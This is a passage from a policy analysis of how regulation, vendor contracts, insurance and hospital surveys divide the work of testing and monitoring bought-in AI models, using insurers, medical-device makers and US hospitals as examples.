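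Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for managing AI that affects consumers, including AI from other companies. The insurer should investigate each vendor and its model to make sure that the resulting decisions meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer itself. Where "appropriate and available", its contracts should include audit rights and oblige the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Audit rights may not be available to an insurer that needs a dominant vendor's model. The programme should also cover validation, testing and checks for drift, but the bulletin doesn't set pass marks.

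Commissioners are now working out how to examine insurers on this. Mills describes a 12-state pilot of a standard evaluation tool, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening the pilot's scope.

The NAIC's separate project on third-party data and models would go further by bringing regulators into direct contact with vendors. In a December 2025 draft, the NAIC (2025) proposed vendor registration, access for regulators and a model filing process that each state could use at its discretion. The draft applied to all insurance functions that directly affect consumers. In *NAIC's Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes*, the law firm Carlton Fields expected registration and annual attestations to be unpopular.

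The project then narrowed. The NAIC working group's March *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records a consensus to begin with a registry, and with pricing and underwriting (the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms). The current draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), dated 8 July, covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies, and makes the registry voluntary.

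A vendor that registered would describe its governance and each model's purpose, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would report material changes and answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. Every year, a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the governance programme works and that the models comply with insurance law in each state where insurers use them.

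Suppose a startup scores the condition of roofs from aerial photographs, and forty home insurers use its scores to set prices. Under the draft, the scores count as "pricing data" because that term includes the output of another company's model, so the startup would be a data vendor even though it has never set an insurance price. If the startup had adapted a laboratory's general-purpose model, the laboratory would probably not be covered unless it supplied something that insurers used in pricing.

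If a regulator asked for the startup's test results and the startup refused, the regulator could stop insurers from using the scores in its state. That threat gives the voluntary framework some force. But a ban would also hurt the forty insurers, which would have to revise their prices, so a regulator might hesitate to impose one on a vendor with a large market share.

A different weakness of the attestation is that the startup may not know how an insurer uses its score, which partly determines whether the score leads to unlawful discrimination. The NAIC deals with this by leaving insurers responsible for checking that a model suits their customers and for validating, testing and monitoring it. The draft separates the vendor's testing duties from the insurer's more clearly than SR 26-2 or DORA does. A registry would also show regulators which insurers depend on the same model, so a fault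 found at one insurer could prompt them to question the others.

None of this is in force. The working group discussed the draft and the written comments on 12 August, and its *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for that day records no adoption. States would also have to act, and some may need new laws to keep vendors' trade secrets confidential.

### Device makers and their suppliers

American medical-device law puts the main duties on the company that makes the finished device. Since 2 February 2026, the quality rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The device company must choose suppliers based on their ability to meet its requirements, monitor them and keep records. It must also verify what it buys, checking riskier parts more thoroughly. Where applicable, it needs a written agreement that the supplier will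 notify it before making changes that could affect whether the product meets those requirements.

In the stroke example, the device company would have to define what it needs from the vendor's model, keep evidence that the vendor can deliver it, and check the model. The quality rules don't prescribe how many scans to use or how many strokes the model may miss. They also don't apply to companies that make only components, though the FDA encourages those companies to follow them. If the vendor only licenses its model to the device company, the vendor's duties come from their contract, and any notice of a change to the base model has to come through the vendor.

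The FDA's 2026 rules ended an exemption that had generally let device companies withhold their supplier audits from inspectors. An inspector can now see whether a company examined the vendor's testing or just filed a questionnaire.

The FDA is more specific about certain products. Its rule for radiology triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires tests of the software's own accuracy on a sufficient number of cases from important groups, including scans acquired in different ways. The maker must also show that triage is effective, for example by showing that clinicians open urgent scans sooner. Of all the requirements discussed here, this second one comes closest to testing how people work with a model. But it applies before sale, and the maker doesn't have to repeat the test at each hospital.

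Device law also requires both the device company and the hospital to report injuries. The company normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to. The hospital has ten working days to report such a death to the FDA and the company, or a serious injury to the company. The hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, so the company may never learn of a stroke that its software missed but a radiologist caught.

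It is unclear how these rules will develop for generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on the technology's "unique risks" (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

### The hospital's duty to look for discrimination

Hospitals have their own duty under 45 CFR 92.210, part of the federal rules against discrimination in health care. The regulation applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including nearly every American hospital. These organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

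Because age is on the list, the duty covers many clinical scores, including any sepsis alert that uses the patient's age. It might not cover the stroke model if the model's only input is a scan. If that model missed more strokes in women because the vendor trained it mostly on men, the general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem, since sex isn't one of the model's inputs.

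The rule also doesn't define how to test a tool. When the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the rule in 2024, it said it would judge a hospital's efforts partly by the hospital's size and resources and by what the developer had told the hospital. A small hospital whose vendor gave it no useful information could therefore comply by doing little.

### A disclosure rule that is about to end

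Another federal rule, HTI-1, was supposed to give hospitals that information. The government's health IT office (ONC) finalised the rule around the start of 2024. It sets conditions for certifying electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for the developer, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supplies a predictive tool have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these attributes, which include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how it would be monitored. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool covered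 software that had learned from training data, regardless of its purpose or level of risk.

Late in 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 cuts only 14 but still removes the AI requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes the display of source attributes, the duty to manage the tools' risks and the duty to keep both up to date. GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the HTI-1 duties remain in force for about three more weeks.

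ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance was expensive and discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The expected saving of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year in perpetuity, covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the AI labels cost.

Most public comments opposed removing the label, though low use at the bedside is a fair criticism if it is meant for clinicians. Some commenters pointed out that the hospital staff who choose and oversee software are the ones who need this information. They would read it once before buying a tool and again when the tool seemed to be failing.

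The argument about other regulators is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA doesn't review many of the tools built into health records. That leaves the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to find out whether a tool uses age, sex or race. The source attributes were a convenient way to do so, and removing them makes it harder for hospitals to comply with the rule that ONC cites as a reason for removing them.

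Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small hospital buying standard software is less likely to. Without a common list, each buyer may also ask for something different.

### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

The most direct advice on local testing comes from private organizations. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias, and staff training.

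Under this guidance, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested a tool and whether the tests suit the hospital's patients. It should keep checking the tool in use, with more effort for tools closer to decisions about care. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially, for instance to a patient safety organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

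The guidance is voluntary and isn't a condition of accreditation. It sets no pass marks and doesn't require vendors to answer hospitals' questions. It is probably most useful to a hospital that already wants to test a model and needs a plan. If the Joint Commission later made it part of accreditation, most American hospitals would be all but required to validate models locally.

### Which tasks have an owner

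None of these regimes makes anyone responsible for testing the base model. The device company has to verify the parts it buys, but for a general-purpose model it could do this by testing the finished product without examining the laboratory's work. The regimes also require little testing of how staff use a model. The main exception is what the FDA requires before a device is sold.

In American banking and insurance, local validation has a named owner, but only through guidance. In hospitals, it depends on voluntary advice. Vendors are responsible for almost none of the tasks in the table, and laboratories for none. "No one" means the regime names no owner for the task, although another law or a contract might. The table omits HTI-1 because its duties are about to end.

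| Task | US banks: SR 26-2 (not binding; excludes generative AI) | EU financial firms: DORA | US insurers: 2023 bulletin and 2026 draft | US device makers: FDA rules | US hospitals: 45 CFR 92.210 and Joint Commission guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the base model | No one | No one | No one | No one | No one |
| Validating the adapted model | Bank | No one | Insurer; vendor too under the draft | Device company | No one; hospital asks the vendor for evidence (voluntary) |
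| Local validation | Bank | No one | Insurer | No one | Hospital (voluntary) |
| Testing how staff use it | No one | No one | No one | Device company, before sale, for some products | No one |
| Monitoring | Bank | Financial firm, for the service but not its accuracy | Insurer | Device company, largely through complaints | Hospital (voluntary, apart from looking for discrimination) |
| Reporting incidents | No one | Financial firm, for major technical incidents; vendor assists | No one; vendor reports material changes under the draft | Device company and hospital | Hospital (voluntary) |

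## What contracts with AI vendors say

Regulators do not assign responsibility for many safety tasks, so companies have to do so in their contracts with each other. A contract can require a vendor to test its model and share the results, or it can leave the buyer to do the testing and bear any losses. Most of these contracts are private, and the best-known figures on their contents come from one short analysis.

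### The TermScout figures

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, by the lawyer Olga Mack, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary software sold online by subscription. It was published through CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology. Mack had limited access to anonymised data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts.

| Term | AI contracts | Ordinary online software |
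|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor indemnifies the customer against intellectual-property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Vendor warrants that the product complies with its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor may use customers' data for more than delivering the service | 92% | 63% |

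Mack gives no cap amounts, so the 88% of vendors that cap their liability includes those with generous caps as well as tiny ones. People sometimes misquote the figure as the share that cap liability at one month's fees. The 17% causes confusion because it appears twice. The 17% for compliance with documentation should be compared with 42%, and the 17% for compliance with the law should be compared with 36%.

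Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts as in contracts with AI vendors. The bigger difference is that AI vendors rarely promise that their product will work as documented.

Mack doesn't report how many AI contracts she had, when TermScout collected them or how it chose them. She mentions thousands of IT agreements, but that seems to be the total for the whole platform. All six percentages could come from a sample of 24 AI contracts or from many larger samples, but not from a smaller one. If there were only 24, the difference in caps would be fewer than two contracts. The difference in documentation warranties would be harder to put down to chance, because four contracts would have had them, compared with about ten at the ordinary rate.

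The analysis also doesn't distinguish standard terms from negotiated ones. A large bank may negotiate a higher liability cap and a right to inspect test records, while a small clinic accepts the standard terms. A sample of standard terms can show only what the clinic gets. The analysis gives every contract equal weight, whether the product writes advertisements or ranks emergency patients.

According to *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, vendors of standardised AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for the output, but sophisticated customers increasingly ask for accuracy standards, testing and real remedies. This is the firm's impression from its own practice, and it gives no counts.

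In the stroke example, the device company has more bargaining power than the vendor, so it could probably negotiate better terms than the vendor's standard ones. The vendor is much less likely to negotiate better terms with the laboratory.

### Clauses that create safety work

A performance warranty is a promise about how well the product works. Suppose the vendor warrants that its model will find 92% of strokes on scans from the device company's customers. The device company tests the model on 400 scans with confirmed strokes, and the model finds 340, or 85%. The company can demand retraining or a refund, even if no patient has been harmed.

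Missed strokes in a test set, unlike serious failures, happen often enough to count. If a vendor expects its customer to count them, it has a reason to run its own test first.

The contract has to specify the test, including the number of scans, where they come from and which result counts as a breach. With only 100 scans showing strokes, a model that finds 92% of strokes on average would miss 12 or more about one time in ten, and the two companies could then argue over whether the vendor had broken its promise.

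Mack notes that vendors consider rigid warranties hard to apply to AI because its outputs are probabilistic. That is a good reason not to guarantee that every alert is correct, but a vendor can still guarantee an accuracy rate. The law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* urges customers to insist on accuracy thresholds, service levels or a duty to fix the product.

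A warranty that a model complies with its documentation gives the buyer little protection if the documentation is vague. If the manual states only that the software helps radiologists set priorities, almost any model would comply. This should improve in the EU once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, because providers will have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the warranty would then cover that figure.

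Testing rights let the buyer try the product before relying on it. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a lawyers' guide for customers, recommends a pilot on safe data, acceptance criteria the product must meet before it goes live, and a right to run red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The buyer still has to carry out the local validation that these rights allow.

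Audit rights let the buyer inspect what the vendor has done. The guide suggests them for security and data processing, which wouldn't necessarily entitle the device company to see the list of scans behind the vendor's stroke test. The company should ask for the audit clause to mention test records explicitly. It also needs to be able to audit without first suspecting a fault. The occasional checks in the earlier example deterred the vendor only because it would lose its fee if caught, so the contract has to make a missing test a ground for termination.

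Buyers need to hear about model changes early enough to repeat their tests, because earlier results may no longer hold. Suppose the laboratory gives the vendor 60 days' warning that it will retire a model version, and the vendor needs 40 days to retune and test the replacement. If the vendor tells the device company only after finishing that work, the company and every hospital have 20 days left to do their own checks. National Law Review also lists model rollback, a return to the previous version, among the remedies a customer should have, but the vendor can't offer that if the laboratory has switched off the old version.

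An incident clause requires the vendor to tell its customers about safety problems. Without one, a vendor that learned of missed bleeds at one hospital might fix the fault quietly in the next update. The clause is more useful if it also requires customers to report problems to the vendor and covers near misses. American law doesn't require hospitals to report near misses, so a contract may be the device company's only way to hear about them.

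### Terms passed down from the laboratory

The vendor's contract with the laboratory limits what the vendor can safely promise. Suppose the vendor pays the laboratory €60,000 a year and their contract caps the laboratory's liability at that amount, while the vendor's contract with the device company caps the vendor's liability at €400,000. If the base model causes a failure, the vendor may owe the device company €400,000 and recover only €60,000 from the laboratory.

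Vendors often disclaim liability for third-party components. National Law Review advises customers to strike out such disclaimers, because the vendor chose the components and is best placed to check them. This argument works well for a small software library, but less well for a base model that the vendor accesses only over the internet and can't inspect.

The laboratory's terms may also restrict how customers use its model. If they forbid medical diagnosis, the stroke product could violate them from its first day, and the laboratory might be entitled to cut off access. The device company should ask to see those terms before it signs. The written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires would be a natural place to settle such conflicts.

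### When the vendor closes

A small vendor may fail for reasons unrelated to its model. Olive AI, an American company that sold automation software to hospitals, closed in 2023. If the stroke vendor closed, nobody would be left to correct errors or watch for drift, and the model might stop working.

National Law Review recommends clauses on transition help and the return of data. A bankrupt company can't offer much help, so buyers of important software sometimes use escrow. An independent firm holds a copy of the code and releases it to the buyer if the supplier fails. For a fine-tuned model, the escrow would need to include the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the test scans as far as privacy law allows, and the record of how the vendor trained it.

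Escrow may still not work if the laboratory hosts the model, because the vendor might never have had a copy of the weights to deposit. The device company would then need the laboratory's agreement to take over the vendor's account. It would also need engineers who understood the product, or a second vendor willing to take it on.

### Clauses that move the loss

An indemnity covers claims by people outside the contract. The intellectual-property indemnities that Mack counted would help a device company if a photographer or publisher sued over the model's training data or output, but not if patients sued because their treatment came too late. Mack gives no figure for indemnities against injury claims.

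National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity against biased or inaccurate output where they can. It expects some vendors to refuse, and suggests that customers use the refusal as leverage to get bias checks or human review. These may be a better deal than an indemnity if the vendor has little money. The stroke vendor's promise to pay is worth at most €3 million, while a test that it runs prevents €200,000 in expected harm every year.

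Liability caps limit how much of a loss the device company can recover from the vendor. Honigman reports that most AI vendor agreements cap total liability, including indemnities, at 12 months' fees, though it gives no count of agreements. Some contracts add a supercap, a higher limit for particular kinds of harm. The table applies several limits to the €20 million failure. It assumes that the patients collect from the device company, which then claims against the vendor, and that the vendor's test cuts the yearly chance of failure from 2% to 1%.

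| Limit on the vendor's liability | Device company recovers | Share of the loss | Yearly saving to the vendor from the €150,000 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's fees | €33,000 | 0.2% | €330 |
| One year's fees | €400,000 | 2% | €4,000 |
| Supercap of five years' fees | €2 million | 10% | €20,000 |
| No cap | €3 million | 15% | €30,000 |

Even without a cap, the device company bears 85% of the loss, because the vendor has no more money to pay. A supercap above seven and a half years' fees would therefore not increase what the device company recovers. For this vendor, the cap determines who pays €2.6 million after a failure. It has almost no effect on the chance of a failure, since the saving is always far below €150,000 and none of these limits changes whether the vendor tests.

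The effect is very different for the startup with €60 million from investors. A cap at one year's fees cuts the test's annual savings for the startup from €200,000 to €4,000, so it no longer has a financial reason to test. Like the recourse waiver, the cap harms safety most when the vendor could have paid.

### What insurance adds, and what the new exclusions remove

Liability insurance could let the vendor pay out more than its own €3 million. With €12 million of cover, it could pay €15 million in all, the level at which the test becomes worth its price. A fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, would be €240,000 a year without the test and €120,000 with it. Testing would save the vendor €120,000 in premium and €30,000 in its own expected payments, which together equal the cost of the test. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the vendor tested and sets the premium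 accordingly, the condition that Shavell identified.

The device company would also have to raise the cap. A liability policy pays only what the vendor legally owes, so a contract that caps the vendor's liability to the company at €400,000 also caps what the insurer pays the company. If a buyer demands €12 million of insurance but accepts a cap of one year's fees, the insurance protects its patients better than it protects the buyer, because the cap doesn't limit what patients can claim from the vendor.

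Insurers have begun to exclude some of these risks. According to Honigman, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in 2025 for general liability policies sold in 2026. The exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI includes nearly any machine-based system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. Several large insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar wording.

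A patient's brain damage is bodily injury. An insurer could argue that it arose out of generative AI, because the vendor built the stroke product from a general-purpose model that can write text. The product itself only reorders a list, which is hardly generating content, but the companies might not know whether the insurer was right until a court decided.

Vendors also buy technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers losses from faulty technology services. Honigman warns that these policies often exclude losses from hallucinations (false output that looks like fact), intellectual-property infringement and data leaked through a model's output. The hospital may be worse off, because this insurance is for companies that supply technology and probably doesn't cover a hospital that only uses another company's product. The hospital's professional liability policy may also exclude claims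 that come from relying on third-party AI.

National Law Review offers the common advice that customers should have the vendor name them as an additional insured, which gives them protection under the vendor's policy. But Honigman points out that an additional insured gets no more than the policy covers. Asking for the policy's exclusions is more useful than asking for the certificate, because a hospital with a certificate may still find that the policy excludes the harm it feared.

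The insurance market may improve, since some insurers now sell separate AI policies, though few vendors have bought them. Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025 and that insurance fully covered only about half of those losses. Honigman doesn't give their size, so the figures are weak evidence of how much money is at risk.

### The vendors' case for caps

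Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability, because their fees may be far too low to cover the possible harm. In the stroke example, the expected loss without a test is €400,000 a year, the same as the vendor's annual fee. If the vendor ran the test and bore the remaining loss, those two costs would take €350,000 of the fee and leave €50,000 for engineers, computing and everything else. A vendor with full liability would have to charge much more or leave the market.

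Morgan Lewis describes two further arguments. A model's output depends partly on what the customer feeds into it, and the customer may ignore the conditions for using it. A vendor that paid for every consequence would be insuring decisions it can't control. Honigman adds that a vendor unable to buy insurance has few ways to limit its risk other than capping its liability, so a low cap may reflect a lack of insurance as well as bargaining power.

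These arguments justify some limit on what a vendor owes, but they don't justify refusing to test. The expected loss also exists whoever bears it, and if the device company does, the vendor's price reflects less of the product's true cost.

Morgan Lewis proposes that each side bear the risks it controls. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specification, testing suitably and choosing its tools. The customer would be responsible for its own data and instructions, any changes it made, and decisions it made without the human review the parties had agreed on. Liability for ordinary defects would stay under the general cap, with correction as the first remedy. Specific risks could have separate or higher caps.

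For the stroke product, the vendor would pay if its model missed small bleeds on the scanners named in the contract, and the device company would pay if it had set the alert threshold too high. This split comes close to the principle that the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, should pay for it. It also gives each company a reason to prevent the errors it controls.

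Assigning liability depends on knowing what went wrong. If the vendor keeps the logs and the device company sets the threshold, neither can prove its case alone, so the contract has to give both access to the records. The human-review condition is also open to abuse. The product decides which scans a radiologist reads first, but because the radiologist eventually reads every scan, the vendor could argue that the radiologist should have read one sooner. National Law Review recommends that the order form state how human review affects the vendor's liability and that customers keep proof that the review took place.

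### Model clauses for public buyers

Small buyers could get better terms from a ready-made contract than from bargaining. The European Commission produced *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to support a group of public buyers, but states that the clauses don't reflect its official position. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the clauses aren't binding and that a lighter template exists for systems that aren't high-risk. The commentary accompanying the clauses suggests that private companies may also find some of them useful.

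The high-risk clauses give the supplier a good deal of work:

- It must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and must test it again in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks.
- It must hand over its test records, keep the logs it controls and correct any breach of the clauses at once.
- It must accept an audit once a year, and another after a substantial modification.

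The second test in the first item is a form of local validation, which neither the AI Act nor most of the sector rules assign to a supplier. A state-run hospital that bought the stroke product on these terms could require the device company to test it on the hospital's own scanners. The hospital would normally pay the auditor and cover the supplier's reasonable audit costs, but it would owe the supplier nothing if the audit found a breach.

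The clauses cover financial liability less thoroughly. The supplier's indemnity covers infringements of intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, so it probably doesn't cover a patient's injury. The clauses contain no liability cap or general liability terms, so the hospital has to find these elsewhere or write them itself.

The EU model clauses also leave open the hardest question, which is how accurate the system must be. The annex on accuracy contains only a heading and an instruction to describe the required levels. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, calls the article on accuracy an "empty shell". He found that the 2025 update changed little of substance and that its commentary gave buyers hardly any help with the blank annexes.

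He had made a broader criticism of the first version in 2023. He argued that public buyers without technical staff would either copy existing standards into the annexes or let suppliers propose the content, and that the few buyers able to fill in the annexes well had little need of the clauses. He also feared that a buyer might think signing the clauses had dealt with the risk. He wanted an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

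A template has to leave some blanks, because no single accuracy level suits every use. But Sanchez-Graells's suggestion of a library of worked-out options is practical. A completed annex for stroke triage, with a minimum detection rate, a number of scans and a list of scanners, would save each hospital from writing its own. Even without such an annex, a hospital that uses the clauses gets audit and testing rights it might not have known to ask for.

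These clauses cover the sale to the hospital. For contracts between the device company and its suppliers, the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms. The Act's *Recital 90*, which explains this power, states only that the Commission "could" develop them and should consider the needs of particular sectors. In June 2026 Schnurr still treated the terms as something the office may develop. He warned that suppliers might withhold their products from high-risk uses, including medical ones, if the duty to share information seemed uncertain or excessive. Clear terms could reduce the uncertainty, but terms that demanded too much could drive away a laboratory for which hospitals are a small market.

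### Doctors, hospitals and the frontier laboratories

These contracts affect doctors, who usually don't sign them. On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a framework on who should answer for harm from clinical AI. The framework builds on the AMA's earlier guidance on governing the technology (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Because doctors have little say over much of how these tools are built and introduced, the AMA objects to making them the last barrier against harm to patients.

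The AMA wants accountability to fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test is similar. For the stroke product, it would make the vendor responsible for the model's accuracy, the hospital for how staff use the list, and the radiologist for a scan he or she opened and misread.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses. An indemnity can protect either side, and one that protects the vendor can undo the division of responsibility that the AMA wants. If the hospital had promised to cover the device company for all claims "arising from clinical use", the patients would collect €20 million from the device company, which would then demand the same sum from the hospital. The hospital would pay for a fault in a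 model it could never inspect, and the companies able to fix the model would have less reason to do so.

Two weeks later the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors.

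The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from these proposals. Its insurance proposal would help when a vendor has too few assets to pay damages, but compulsory cover is of little use if insurers exclude the relevant injuries. Protecting physicians from liability is riskier, because a radiologist is sometimes the last person who can catch a missed stroke, and broad protection could weaken the incentive to look. Much would depend on whether using the software "as intended" includes checking the scans it ranked low.

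Contracts can already shift responsibility towards doctors. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to physicians. The family that brought the claim had no part in negotiating that licence. Medical Brief quotes the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen as saying that the companies may blame one another, and may already have reallocated liability among themselves by contract.

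AI agents make responsibility even harder to divide. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference in October that many health systems and frontier laboratories were in a "standoff" over who would control agents and be responsible for them. He named no hospital or laboratory, and no one else in the article confirms the dispute. His organisation includes both health systems and technology companies, so he is well placed to hear about it, but his reported remarks don't cover what either side has offered.

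Anderson said hospitals worry that AI agents will leave the hospitals' protected systems and expose patients' records. In most states, he said, the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. It is hard to divide the risk according to who controls the agent, because the hospital decides which records it can open, the AI lab shapes how it behaves, and neither chooses each step. A clause that leaves the final decision to a doctor makes little sense when the agent acts before any doctor has reviewed that decision.

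Some companies may accept more of this risk voluntarily. Anderson named Utah as a state that is thinking about dividing liability between the parties. He also cited Doctronic, a company that is trying out AI for renewing prescriptions there and has taken out malpractice insurance. He thought this might be an early sign that technology companies expect to share liability for partly autonomous products. For a hospital, such a policy could be worth more than an indemnity capped at a year's fees, if it covers what the agent does without a doctor's approval.

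## Surveys of who evaluates bought-in models

Rules and contracts show who is supposed to test bought-in models, but to find out who actually does, researchers and regulators have mostly asked the firms that buy them. The most detailed answers come from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys them every year about their information technology, with funding from the federal health IT office.

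### What American hospitals report

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or the chance that someone will miss an appointment. Among hospitals with models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, but only 44% said they had done so for bias, for instance by checking whether a model raises more false alarms for patients of one race than another.

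According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 79% of these hospitals used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, 59% used models from another outside developer and 54% had developed some themselves. About a quarter used only models from their records company. The most common supplier in this survey is therefore an established software company rather than a startup, but hospitals have the same reasons to test models from either.

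*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the full range of answers, from "all models" to "none", plus "don't know". In 2023, 63% of hospitals with models had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had evaluated some or a few. Nong's figures, including the 61%, evidently count only the first group, so the other 39% includes hospitals that evaluated some or a few of their models.

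By 2024 the share that had evaluated all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. In answer to a new question that year, 58% said they evaluated or monitored all or most models after putting them into use. The 2024 figures rise to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring if they include hospitals that tested only a few models.

On accuracy, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% that said they had tested none of their models. The "don't know" share was 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. These answers came from the person the hospital considered most knowledgeable about its health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital can't be managing them very closely.

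### Hospitals with fewer resources

The averages combine groups of hospitals with very different rates. The table, based on Chang and colleagues' data, shows the share of model-using hospitals in each group that had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually remote.

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
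|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Using the leading records software | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using other records software | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Accuracy testing became more common in hospitals that belong to a system, and the gap between them and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35. The slight fall among independent hospitals could easily be due to chance, since only 37% of them used predictive AI, but there is no sign that they are catching up. Customers of the leading records company also pulled ahead of other hospitals. That comparison doesn't adjust for a hospital's size or wealth, so it can't show whether the company's software makes testing easier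 or whether better-equipped hospitals tend to buy it.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* summarises the reasons Nong's team suggested why a hospital might not test. Testing costs money and takes skills the hospital may lack, nobody pays for it, and staff may underestimate the harm or think that testing isn't required. These are plausible guesses rather than survey results. Staff who think testing isn't required would mostly be right, because American hospitals have no general legal duty to validate a model locally.

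### Bought or built

Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to report local evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the similar skills needed to build and test a model. Nong, quoted in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf models that may have been designed for quite different patients. If so, the hospitals that most need to test their models are the least likely to do it.

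However, the survey can't show how often hospitals test the models they buy, because the question covers all of a hospital's models together. Suppose a hospital built five of its eight models, bought the other three, and tests only the five it built. It can truthfully answer "most" and count as a hospital that evaluates its models, although it has never tested a vendor's product. About half of the hospitals with models had developed some themselves, so this could affect a large part of the sample.

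The distinction between bought and built models is also becoming less clear. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) think that most of what hospitals call self-developed AI consists of commercial models they have modified, for example by adding their own instructions. Such a hospital may write good instructions but lack the statisticians to test the result.

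In 2024 the Association also asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group, and a quarter named four. The most common answers were a special AI committee (66%) and the heads of departments (60%). Several overseers might catch more errors, or each might assume that another had tested the model. The survey listed only people and groups inside the hospital or its parent system, so hospitals could not report that they left testing to the vendor.

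### Generative AI spread before testing did

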